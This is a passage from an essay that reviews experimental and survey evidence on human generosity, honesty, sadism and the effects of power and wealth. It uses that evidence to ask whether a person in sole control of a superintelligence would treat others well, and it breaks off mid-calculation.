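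In the fourth version, both students first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Only 28 percent of dictators then took any of the other student's money. People are evidently more reluctant to take what someone has worked for. This reluctance might protect what people already own, but it would give them no claim on new wealth that a superintelligence created without their help.

### When people don't know they are in a study

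Students who come to a laboratory, receive money and read instructions about sharing it may guess that they are supposed to share. In 2013 Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tested people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Robert Kurzban's *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes their method. A researcher approached people waiting alone at bus stops in Las Vegas, claimed to be late for a ride to the airport, and offered them $20 in casino chips. Another researcher stood nearby, talking on the phone. In one version, the first researcher added that the recipient could split the chips with "that guy" however they liked.

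None of the 60 people in these two versions gave him any chips, so the true share of people who would give is probably below 5 percent. People shared only in a third version, in which they knew they were in a study, according to AcaWiki's *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*.

A reader commenting on Decision Science News (2013) objects that the man on the phone was a random passer-by, while the stranger in a laboratory has also turned up for the experiment and has some claim to a share. Most people walk past strangers every day without giving them money and don't think of this as selfish.

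Stoop (2012) got a very different result in *From the lab to the field*, where people received an envelope of cash meant for someone else. They didn't know about the experiment either, but about half returned the money. In further experiments, Stoop (2013) found that people behaved equally well whether or not they were students, were in a laboratory, or knew they were being studied.

The two results are compatible if people feel a stronger duty to return what belongs to someone else than to share a gift. Ethnographers also recorded respect for property in many more societies than they recorded fair division. If a controller's conscience worked the same way, it would more reliably keep them from robbing people than get them to share.

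### Words and deeds

Most of the evidence that people everywhere value care and fairness comes from what they say. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, 1997) reports experiments in which people had to assign one task to themselves and another to someone else. One task offered a chance to win a prize, and the other was dull. Sixteen of 20 people took the better task for themselves, though only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

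The researchers then suggested to another 20 people that flipping a coin would be fair. Ten of them flipped it in private, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten only about 1 percent of the time, so several of the nine had probably ignored the result. Batson uses the term "moral hypocrisy" for wanting to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires.

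Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, reports that people who flipped the coin rated the morality of their decision 7.11 out of 9, while those who didn't flip it rated theirs 3.56. People who described themselves as morally responsible were no fairer than others. But when people made the decision facing a mirror, those who flipped the coin took the better task exactly half the time. Batson thinks the mirror made it harder for them to ignore the gap between their standards and their behavior.

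More sophisticated moral reasoning doesn't necessarily make people behave better either. In *Moral reasoning and moral competence as predictors of cooperative behavior* (2023), Miranda-Rodríguez, Leenen and colleagues gave 189 Mexican students two tests of moral thinking and had them play the prisoner's dilemma. The students' test scores did not directly predict how often they cooperated, but those who did well on both tests were less likely to stop cooperating after a partner took advantage of them.

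### Money or someone else's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose between money and sparing someone pain. Each participant received £20 and made 20 decisions about electric shocks to another person. Spending £1 on a decision prevented the shock, spending part of the £1 weakened it, and spending nothing allowed the strongest shock. At the end, the researchers multiplied the money each participant had left by a random number of up to ten.

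To make the setup convincing, the researchers had participants meet the other person, who was really an actor, feel a mild shock themselves and watch what they believed was live video of the actor's hand. Participants kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another group, who only read a short description and imagined what they would do, said they would keep £1.53 on average. When the researchers asked 88 people to predict the result, 74 percent expected participants to be kinder when the shocks were real.

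Only 20 people made the real decisions, and the comparison was not quite fair, because those who read the description were asked about the whole £20 at once. A further experiment suggests that the readers' answers were misleading because the description was so brief. When people met the actor, felt the sample shock and went through all 20 decisions with imaginary money, they kept about as much as those with real money. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2024) used a much simpler dictator game, in which 1,195 people also gave the same amount on average whether the £1 they were dividing was real or imaginary.

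Participants in the real version still spent £7.48 each to reduce a stranger's pain. If every multiple from one to ten was equally likely, that cost each of them about £41 in expected winnings.

Experiments by the psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues are more encouraging. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes how participants choose between different amounts of money and different numbers of painful shocks, which go either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. People typically give up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. But *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* reports that this extra concern for the stranger disappeared when people were trying to avoid losing money rather than to gain it. A controller might therefore be kind when deciding how to use new wealth, but much less kind when protecting people would mean giving up something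 the controller already had, such as control of the superintelligence.

### Lost wallets

The largest experiment on honesty outside a laboratory gives a much better impression of people. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant gave each one to an employee at a bank, hotel, museum, post office or other public place, claimed to have found it in the street, and left. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held about $13 in local currency.

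Employees contacted the owner about 40 percent of the time when the wallet had no money and 51 percent when it did. Money increased the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94, and 72 percent of employees contacted the owner. The public and a group of leading economists had predicted that more money would make people less honest.

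Cohn and colleagues think there are two reasons for this. Employees cared somewhat about the owner, since they were more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which was useless to anyone else. They also didn't want to see themselves as thieves. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it had more money in it.

Fear of getting caught probably doesn't explain the result, because security cameras and the presence of other people made little difference. The share of employees who emailed the owner ranged from about three quarters in Switzerland to about one in seven in China. But part of that gap comes from counting only emails. When other researchers repeated the experiment in China in 2023, many employees who never emailed the owner had kept the wallet safe.

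The desire not to see oneself as a thief might still work on someone with absolute power, because it doesn't depend on anyone else knowing. But the person has to recognize the act as theft. That is easy with a wallet, which has one owner whose name is inside. A controller who took over the world's resources could call it taxation, national security or a fairer distribution, and might believe it.

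### Rolling dice in private

In *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies* (2016), Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz measured how honest people are when nobody can check. In 23 countries, 2,568 young people rolled a die in private and reported the number. Reporting a 1 to 5 earned them that many units of money, and reporting a 6 earned nothing. The researchers could not tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports would earn an average of 2.5 units and completely selfish ones 5.

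The average in every country was far below 5. Participants rolled the die twice but were supposed to report only the first roll. Reporting the better of the two would give an average of 5 − 55/36, or about 3.47, which likely explains why many countries were near that figure. People seem to have found it easier to misreport the first roll when they had actually seen the number they reported. Participants from countries with more corruption, tax evasion and electoral fraud claimed more on average, so honesty without enforcement seems to depend partly on the society someone grows up in.

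In a 2019 review of 90 such experiments, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the reward hardly changed this.

A controller, however, would act through an AI, and that may make dishonesty easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues had some people report die rolls themselves and others leave the reporting to a machine. About 95 percent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. When people only had to tell the machine how much to favour profit over accuracy, more than 80 percent cheated. They didn't have to lie themselves or tell the machine to lie. A controller could similarly ask a superintelligence for "stability" and let it decide how to treat the opposition.

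### Does power change people?

Powerful people may behave badly because power changed them or because bad people are more likely to seek it. To separate these explanations, researchers have to assign power themselves.

Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues tested this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders in their games decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could increase their own pay in ways that reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders were more likely to do this if they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 people, those who scored higher for honesty began by taking less, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone were the most corrupt.

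These leaders played for money in a laboratory, and they may have been more tempted as they gained power without changing in character. Even if so, a controller's subjects would have little reason to feel safer, because a controller would face more temptation than any leader ever has.

Robert Caro, biographer of US president Lyndon Johnson, thinks that power reveals what people are like. A 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues supports his view. Participants wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day, then decided how many points, up to ten, to take from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, regardless of how important being moral was to their sense of who they were. Among those who wrote about having power, people who placed a lot of importance on being moral took about 5.5 points, and people who placed less importance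 on it took about 7.5.

If Caro is right, absolute power would make some controllers kinder than anyone expected and others worse, so choosing the right person would matter more. But remembering a time when one had power is very different from having it. A 2018 review by Michael Schaerer and colleagues also found that many experiments compared people who felt powerful with people who felt powerless, without a neutral group, so some effects that researchers attributed to power may have come from lacking it.

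Other famous findings about power have held up less well. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" for a couple of minutes raised testosterone and made people take more risks. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested 200 people and found neither effect, and Carney has since said she doesn't believe the effects are real.

In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, ordinary students seemed to become cruel within days when Philip Zimbardo made them prison guards, but recordings later revealed that his team had urged them to be tough. When Haslam and Reicher set up a similar prison for the BBC in 2001, the guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them. So putting someone in charge is not enough to make them a tyrant. But the BBC's guards were being filmed for television, and unlike them, a controller of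 superintelligence would not have to fear an uprising.

### Diplomats who didn't have to pay

People are rarely immune from punishment, but until 2002 diplomats in New York could ignore parking fines without penalty, and they left more than 150,000 unpaid in five years. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007) that Kuwait's diplomats averaged about 250 unpaid fines each per year, while those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and several other countries had none.

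Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more unpaid fines. They all had the same immunity, so the difference must have come from something else, such as the habits they brought with them or what their governments expected. The city then began taking away the special licence plates of diplomats who didn't pay, and unpaid fines fell by about 98 percent.

On parking, Glaucon was therefore largely right about the Kuwaitis but wrong about the Norwegians. Some people do keep to rules that nobody enforces. Most of those who didn't changed their behaviour once they faced a modest penalty, but nobody could impose even a modest penalty on a controller of superintelligence.

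### From small stakes to absolute power

People might behave differently if the stakes were larger than a few dollars. A 2019 meta-analysis by Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay found that people in dictator games give a slightly smaller share when the sum is larger.

Spiekermann describes a dictator game in which 701 people on a German newspaper's website decided how to divide €1,000 or €3,000 with another player. Even when the other player would not learn which sum the dictator had, only about 15 percent gave €500 or less out of the €3,000. But the organizers paid only one pair. Each participant had roughly a 1 in 700 chance that their decision would count, so a promise of €1,500 cost about €2 on average.

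In another experiment, Ryan Dwyer, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave $10,000 from two anonymous donors to each of 200 people in several countries, to spend within three months. On average, people spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including about $1,700 on charity. Those who kept their spending private were about as generous as those who shared it on Twitter. Much of the money went to family and friends, and everyone knew that researchers would see how they had spent it.

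These results suggest that generosity doesn't vanish as soon as serious money is involved. But $10,000 is a tiny stake compared with control of the world. No ethics committee would let a participant imprison a rival or starve a city, so the experiments only measure how people behave when the worst thing they can do is fairly mild.

These studies also usually record only a few decisions. Suppose a controller has a 99 percent chance of resisting each serious temptation, independently of the others. The chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Real decisions are not independent, since someone with firm principles may resist every time. But a controller who gave in once could make the result permanent.

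Laboratory experiments probably understate a controller's generosity in one respect. A player in the dictator game who gives away $1 loses $1, while a controller, as Herd points out, could help people while giving up almost nothing. Many people who would keep $10 rather than share it with a stranger would surely cure the stranger's cancer if they lost nothing by doing so. But sharing power would still require a sacrifice, because a controller can't give other people a real say in the world's future without giving up some control over it.

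## Does everyone who might gain control hold the shared values?

Nearly everyone would cure a stranger's cancer if it took no effort. A few people wouldn't bother, and a few might enjoy watching the stranger die. Every society may condemn such people, but one of them could still gain control of a superintelligence.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) describe the people who worry them most using four malevolent traits. Psychopathy combines a lack of empathy and guilt with boldness, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and an excessive need for admiration. Machiavellianism is a readiness to deceive and manipulate others for one's own ends. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

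People have these traits to different degrees, and those who score high on one tend to score high on the others. Many people enjoy seeing a political opponent embarrassed, but few would enjoy watching someone torture that opponent.

### How do psychologists measure these traits?

The standard test for psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. An assessor interviews the person, checks their records and scores them from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items. A total of 30 or more out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy.

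Most other measures are questionnaires. In the Short Dark Tetrad (described in PsyPost), people rate how much they agree with seven statements for each of the four traits. Questionnaires about sadism include statements such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt". Many people would be reluctant to admit this, so *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) warns that the answers probably understate how common sadism is.

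Some researchers study sadism by watching what people do instead. In one method, participants believe they are killing live bugs in a grinder and then report how they feel. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) found that only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. But Lobbestael and colleagues point out that people who score high on sadism questionnaires don't always behave sadistically in these experiments.

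### How common are psychopathy and sadism?

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 people. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) used a general personality test to look for psychopathy in 682 people. The table compares their estimates with some figures for sadism.

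| What researchers counted | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all measures combined | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy, other measures | 5.4% |
| Psychopathy, Spanish sample | about 0.55% |
| Milder psychopathy, Spanish sample | about 1.65% |
| Mild sadism, student samples | about 7% |
| Sexual pleasure from inflicting pain | 2–5% |

The estimates for psychopathy differ partly because researchers use different cutoffs. Two of the student studies counted anyone who scored at least 3 on half of 16 questionnaire items. The Spanish study required people to have at least three quarters of the traits in most definitions of psychopathy, each to an unusual degree. The PCL-R also weighs crime heavily, since Hare developed it in prisons. Its items include juvenile delinquency and breaking parole, so it may miss ruthless people who have never been caught.

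The rate also depends on who is sampled. The combined rate was 8.1 percent among students but 1.9 percent in samples from the wider community. In the Spanish study, psychology students recruited their relatives and friends, who may not be typical. Its rate of 0.55 percent amounts to only about four of 682 people.

Estimates of how many people are narcissists depend heavily on the definition. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two estimates from the same survey of 43,093 Americans. The share with narcissistic personality disorder was 6.2 percent if only one symptom had to cause distress or problems in daily life, and 1 percent if every symptom had to. A narcissist who was perfectly happy and successful would not count under either definition, but could be more dangerous with a superintelligence than one who was struggling.

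A lack of empathy also differs from a wish to hurt people. Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues (2026), in *Psychopathy and Sadism*, report that psychopathy and sadism are only moderately related in most samples. One meta-analysis covering 5,161 people found a correlation of 0.24. But in a study of 1,076 German students, questionnaires for the two traits measured almost the same thing.

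The people who matter most to Herd's argument are those who want others to suffer more than they want them to be happy, but none of these studies counted such people. *What is malevolence?* reports that about 17 percent of more than 37,000 survey respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Many of those who agreed were probably thinking of one or two people they hated, and might still wish everyone else well. The survey is therefore compatible with Herd's guess that fewer than one person in a hundred is plainly sadistic towards most others, but it doesn't confirm it.

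### Are such people more likely to become leaders?

The 2021 meta-analysis provides little evidence about how common psychopathy is among people at the top of organizations. Only three of its studies looked at people in organizations, with a combined rate of 12.9 percent. One of them found the highest rate in the meta-analysis, about one in five, among 261 purchasing and supply professionals in an Australian organization. News headlines have claimed a similar rate for chief executives. Another of the three studies covered an advertising agency where almost half the participants were low-level employees.

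Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 studies of psychopathy and leadership. They found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, though the link was weak, according to Iowa State University (2018). In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms add that these leaders were slightly less effective than others and that their employees strongly disliked them. But they conclude that organizations fail to screen such people out, at least if they are men.

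Other evidence suggests that being unpleasant doesn't help people gain power. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) followed up 457 people who had taken a personality test at university about 14 years earlier. Those who had been selfish, combative and manipulative had no more power at work than anyone else, and a second study of 214 people found the same. Their aggression helped them gain power, but their lack of generosity held them back by about as much. Outgoing people did gain more power, which may also explain the success of narcissists. The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders because they are more outgoing.

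Politics may attract or reward different people than business does. *What is malevolence?* cites a study in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a five-point scale of malevolent traits in general. That is a large gap, but the candidates answered only six questions about themselves, and students may not represent the rest of the population well.

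Most of this research compares averages, but a small difference in averages can go with a proportionally larger one at the extremes. If malevolence follows a bell curve and leaders average just 0.2 standard deviations higher than ordinary people, 1.7 percent of leaders will reach the level that only 1 percent of ordinary people reach. If leaders average a full standard deviation higher, about 9 percent will. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for heads of state or the heads of AI companies, who are too few and too guarded for psychologists to test properly.

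### Malevolent dictators

Althaus and Baumann think history provides the clearest evidence. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. After the failed attempt to assassinate Hitler in 1944, his government filmed the plotters' slow deaths by hanging. Albert Speer, one of Hitler's ministers, recalled that Hitler had the film shown repeatedly, though accounts differ. All three also built huge personality cults.

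Althaus and Baumann argue that this is no coincidence, because where there is no rule of law, people reluctant to murder rivals or betray friends are at a serious disadvantage. Malevolent people may also want power more than others do. Those with enough self-control to avoid prison can be charming and hard to recognize. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill thought Chamberlain a fool for it, but was confident that he was right to trust Stalin.

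Such people can also have sincere moral convictions. Before he came to power, Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism. Hitler tried to put his dinner guests off meat by describing the suffering of animals in slaughterhouses. So a controller's sincere concern for one cause or one kind of being is weak evidence that they would treat everyone else well.

It is hard to know how much these men's personalities mattered. Althaus and Baumann accept that fanatical ideologies have probably done more harm than malevolent personalities, and that power itself may make people worse. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who killed millions. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm, which suggests that a leader's character can make a great difference.

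The next such ruler might be much harder to remove. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AI and the ability to live forever as a digital mind.

### Does gaining power require cruelty or competence?

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka accepts that powerful people are somewhat more likely to be evil, but thinks competence matters far more. His best guess is that Putin is more evil than about 90 percent of people, which would still leave millions of Russians at least as bad. He also argues that rulers face so much competition that their minds have to work well, which should rule out many of the people who would do the worst things. This argument gets some support from a review of 166 samples, reported by PsyPost, which found that psychopathic employees tend to do their jobs less well.

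Enjoying cruelty could also make it harder to gain power. An ambitious politician may have to ruin a rival, but one who ruins people for fun makes needless enemies and frightens away allies. Cameron Anderson, who led the research on disagreeable people, told Medical Xpress (2020) that his findings don't directly apply to elections, but that alliances are important to power everywhere.

One commenter on Habryka's essay replies that the process of gaining power selects above all for callousness. Another describes acquaintances who won scholarships for their "leadership potential" and who love crushing other people's wills. Callousness might help someone gain power even if sadism doesn't, and the two traits often occur together.

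Even if Habryka is right that selection is mostly for competence, cruel people could still be heavily overrepresented among rulers. Narrowing Russia's roughly 144 million people down to one ruler takes about 27 halvings. If cruel people are ten times as likely as others to reach the top, their advantage accounts for only about 3.3 of those halvings (2^3.3 ≈ 10), and competence and luck could account for the rest.

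Someone taking control of a superintelligence might need allies less than Stalin or Putin did. The head of a training program might need help from only a few colleagues, or none, and would need to hide their character only until the system worked.

### What are the odds of a sadistic controller?

Suppose that 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy, and that each of them is ten times as likely to gain control as someone without that trait. This is like a lottery among 1,000 people in which the ten sadists get ten tickets each and the other 990 people get one each. The sadists hold 100 of the 1,090 tickets, so the chance that a sadist gains control is about 9 percent.

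In general, if a share *p* of people are like this and each is *k* times as likely as others to gain control, the chance that the controller is one of them is

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

Neither number is well known. The table shows how the result changes with both.

| Share of people with more sadism than empathy | Half as likely to gain control | Equally likely | 3 times as likely | 10 times as likely | 30 times as likely |
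|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |

The first column applies if cruel people lose more allies than they frighten into obedience. The last column might apply in a country where people rise by informing on colleagues and killing rivals.

The chance of the worst possible outcome could be lower than these figures, because some sadists might torment only a few enemies or lose interest in cruelty. It could also be higher, because the table leaves out fanatics, who could create a hell for the wicked without enjoying anyone's pain, and people who would cause suffering through indifference.

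Herd already accepts a 1 to 10 percent risk of something truly horrible, so a 9 percent chance of a sadistic controller need not change his cautious optimism about the average controller.

But a bound on the worst outcomes would require a chance of zero, and no number in the table is zero. Even in the most hopeful case, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the controller is a sadist. If 0.1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy, that is about 8 million people, and the bound fails if even one of them could gain control and would use it to cause vast suffering.

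Screening could improve the odds. In the lottery, a test that caught eight of the ten sadists, and nobody else, would cut the chance of a sadistic winner from 9 percent to 2 percent. But *What is malevolence?* warns that no existing test is immune to manipulation, especially by intelligent people who know what the examiners want to hear. Someone who seized a superintelligence by force could also skip the test.

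## Do security and abundance make people more generous?

Most people who might gain control of a superintelligence would rather see others happy than miserable, but they put themselves first. Seth Herd thinks absolute power would make them better people. He thinks those who say that power corrupts are confusing holding power with competing for it.

### Herd's case for secure power

Herd accepts that power and cruelty have usually gone together, but points out that no ruler has ever been safe. A king who lost his throne might face torture or death, along with his family, so he had good reason to crush anyone who threatened him. He also lived off his subjects' labour, so treating them better made him poorer. A controller of superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone else rich without noticing the cost.

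Herd therefore expects secure power to "purify" people who start out even slightly kind. He points out that powerful people usually look after their children and pets, and he believes happy people almost never abuse those in their power. He expects a controller to be happy because they could ask the superintelligence how to be.

One of Herd's examples is the last period of serfdom in Russia. He says sadism towards serfs was fairly rare, and that some of the worst abuse came from nobles who faced financial ruin and squeezed their serfs to save themselves. On this account, the nobles cared about their serfs a little, but not enough to lose money for their sake. This is weak evidence, since Herd says he learned everything he knows about the period by asking two AI models.

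Herd's optimistic estimates are based on these arguments and include a substantial chance of a nearly ideal future. They also include a 1 to 10 percent risk of a truly horrible outcome, mainly from people so sadistic, or so lacking in empathy, that no amount of safety would improve them.

Herd and his opponent, cousin_it, would both rather nobody built a superintelligence that obeys one person. They disagree about whether many people having their own powerful AI would be even worse. Herd thinks it would, because some of them would build terrible weapons, and their rivalry would bring back the fear that makes people cruel.

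### Rulers who didn't need their subjects

In cousin_it's reading of history, people have usually suffered more under rulers who were less accountable to them. Leopold II, for example, was king of the Belgians, who had a constitution and a parliament, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo. He was good to the Belgians, but in the Congo his agents used forced labour, mutilation and murder to collect rubber. His character was the same in both places, so his situation must explain the difference.

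Herd's explanation is that Leopold wanted money, which a controller would already have. cousin_it anticipates this reply and points out that Native Americans weren't safe even though the early United States didn't need their labour. Herd answers that Americans wanted their land, and a controller who could build on other planets would not need anyone else's. But abundance can't replace every place. A controller who wanted Jerusalem for a single religion would not be satisfied with a copy elsewhere.

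cousin_it also asks why a controller with plenty to spare would spend it on the people who already exist. They could pick out a few favourites, or create new creatures they liked better. In the discussion under the debate, cousin_it adds that if people were good enough by nature, rich countries would not have so much easily preventable homelessness.

Another commenter objects that many people are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. Herd agrees that a controller might have the same worry. But he thinks it is much milder than the fear of torture, and that the simplest way for a controller to win admiration would be to give people what they want.

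Rulers can also stay afraid after the danger has passed. Stalin had already driven his main rivals from power when he began the Great Terror in 1936. Herd could reply that Stalin might still have been overthrown and had no honest adviser to tell him which plots were real. History can't settle this disagreement, because no ruler has ever been as safe as the one Herd imagines.

### Growing up without fear

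Surveys provide better evidence that safety changes people's values. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel (2010) argue that the change depends on existential security, the sense that one can take survival for granted. People who lack it concentrate on staying alive and value order, economic security and conformity, while those who have it can give more weight to "self-expression values", which include tolerance, trust and having a say in public life.

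Inglehart and Welzel's evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples in 97 countries. In the 2005–2007 survey, all the high-income countries ranked high on self-expression values, and all the poorer ones ranked low. The change can also reverse, as they say it did in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression, and in most of the former Soviet Union in the 1990s. Favouritism may follow a similar pattern, since Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found more of it in countries with less effective governments.

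Security would make a controller less likely to impose one moral order on everyone if the controller changed as these societies did. But societies change largely because young people with new values replace old people who die. Inglehart's *Changing Values among Western Publics* describes a 1970 survey of six West European countries. It divided people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists", who put autonomy and self-expression first. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or older, but post-materialists were slightly more numerous among those born after the Second World War.

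By 1970 the older group had lived through two decades of peace and rapid growth, but most still had the priorities of people who had grown up with war and poverty. A single survey can't show whether this was because of when they were born or because they were old. Neither explanation helps Herd much. If childhood fixes these values, a controller who grew up in fear might still put security first even when completely safe. If age makes people more materialist, a controller who lived for centuries might become even more so, unless the superintelligence also kept their mind young. In either case, no younger generation would replace a controller who never died.

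Personal advantages also seem to matter less than the society someone comes from. Inglehart and Welzel found that nationality explained far more of the variation in these values than income or education. Americans with degrees had values closer to those of Americans without degrees than to those of educated Europeans. Becoming rich is therefore unlikely to affect a person's values as much as growing up in a rich country does.

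Tolerance also differs from generosity. Someone may be happy for a gay couple to live next door and still refuse to pay for a stranger's medicine. Cappelen and colleagues found that people in rich countries divided money between strangers and their own groups no more equally than people elsewhere did.

### Rich countries that kept their values

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tested whether countries' values had become more alike, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries had moved further apart on 27 of the 40 values tracked. Disagreement grew most over whether homosexuality is justifiable, where the spread of national averages increased by 141 percent. If wealth made people everywhere more tolerant at the same rate, countries that grew rich together should have changed together.

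Some of this fits Inglehart and Welzel's theory. When Australians were first surveyed, 39 percent named obedience as an important quality in a child, compared with 32 percent of people in Pakistan. In the most recent surveys, the figure had fallen to 18 percent in Australia and risen to 49 percent in Pakistan, which is still far poorer than Australia.

Output per person in both Hong Kong and Canada doubled from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. The average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Jackson and Medvedev emphasize that the gap grew by half. But acceptance also grew by about half in each place, so the example is compatible with wealth making people more tolerant from different starting points.

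Their broader results fit the theory less well. Between the 1980s and the 2020s, average support for personal freedom in such matters rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa, although many Asian countries became much richer.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar are especially relevant because oil and gas fund their governments, so their rulers depend less than most on their subjects' work. Jackson and Medvedev point out that Middle Eastern countries have not become less religious as they have grown richer, and some have become more so. They suggest that Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich long enough for new generations to change the culture. Another possible explanation they give is that Islam became a central part of Arab identity after colonial rule, so people with more wealth and influence emphasize it to distinguish themselves from the West.

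The rulers of both countries are generous to their citizens, who get free health care and pay no income tax. The rulers have been less generous with freedom and with outsiders. Both countries ban sex between men. Nearly nine in ten people in Qatar are foreigners, and until 2020 migrant workers there generally needed their employer's permission to change jobs.

Some of the generosity may also come from fear. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. Danger seems to have made him more generous, although Herd expects safety to make rulers kinder. A controller of superintelligence would have no uprising to prevent and so would lack this motive.

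### Are rich people less generous?

The evidence that wealth makes people selfish looks weaker than it once did. In 2010, Paul Piff and colleagues reported that people of lower social class gave away more in the dictator game. In 2012, they reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off pedestrians at a crossing. The psychologist Gregory Francis replied that the 2012 paper's seven studies were too small to have succeeded so consistently, which made the results hard to believe.

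Larger studies have not found that people of lower social class are more generous. In 2015 Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle analysed surveys with up to about 37,000 participants and found that people of higher social class were more likely to volunteer and to give to charity, and gave a larger share of their income. When Angelos Stamos and colleagues repeated Piff's dictator game twice in 2020, they found no link between class and giving.

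In 2015 Stéphane Côté and colleagues reported that richer Americans were less generous than poorer ones only where inequality was high. If true, this would be worrying for a world with one controller, because no society could be more unequal than one in which a single person controlled everything. But in 2019 Schmukle, Korndörfer and Egloff looked for the same pattern in much larger samples from the United States, Germany and other countries, and did not find it.

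James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop delivered envelopes meant for someone else to rich and poor homes in a Dutch city and counted how many came back. The residents didn't know they were in an experiment. Rich households returned more envelopes. Once the researchers accounted for financial stress and for how much more the money inside was worth to a poor family, they found no difference in how much rich and poor people cared about others.

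This 2021 result supports only part of Herd's argument. Wealth seems to make it easier for people to act on the concern they already have for others, but it doesn't seem to increase that concern.

Other evidence suggests that rich people can be generous when it costs them little. In 2015, Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy had Dutch millionaires play the dictator game with people on low incomes, and the millionaires gave away about €71 of €100 on average. A planet might mean as little to a controller of superintelligence as €100 does to a millionaire.

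But these people may have been generous before they were rich. Lottery winners are more informative because chance decides who wins. In 2006 Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green reported that winning larger sums made Americans more hostile to inheritance taxes and slightly more hostile to redistribution. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald found in 2014 that British winners moved to the right politically and became less egalitarian. This suggests that sudden wealth can make adults more protective of what they have. It doesn't show that winners became less generous, because people can oppose taxes and still give freely.

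Even great wealth doesn't seem to make people give away a much larger share of it. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a paper from Forethought, which researches how AI could change the world, points out that billionaires give only a slightly larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does. But a controller of superintelligence might have so much that giving away a tiny fraction would be enough.

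### The arithmetic of cheap generosity

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, a blog post about people's fear of ending up in a permanent underclass, calculates how small a share of a larger economy would keep people as well off as they are today. If the economy grows a hundredfold, 1 percent would be enough, and if it grows a millionfold, 0.0001 percent would. Americans already give about 2 percent of income to charity.

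To see what a selfish controller might choose, suppose they spend *x* on themselves and *y* on everyone else, and want to make this as large as possible:

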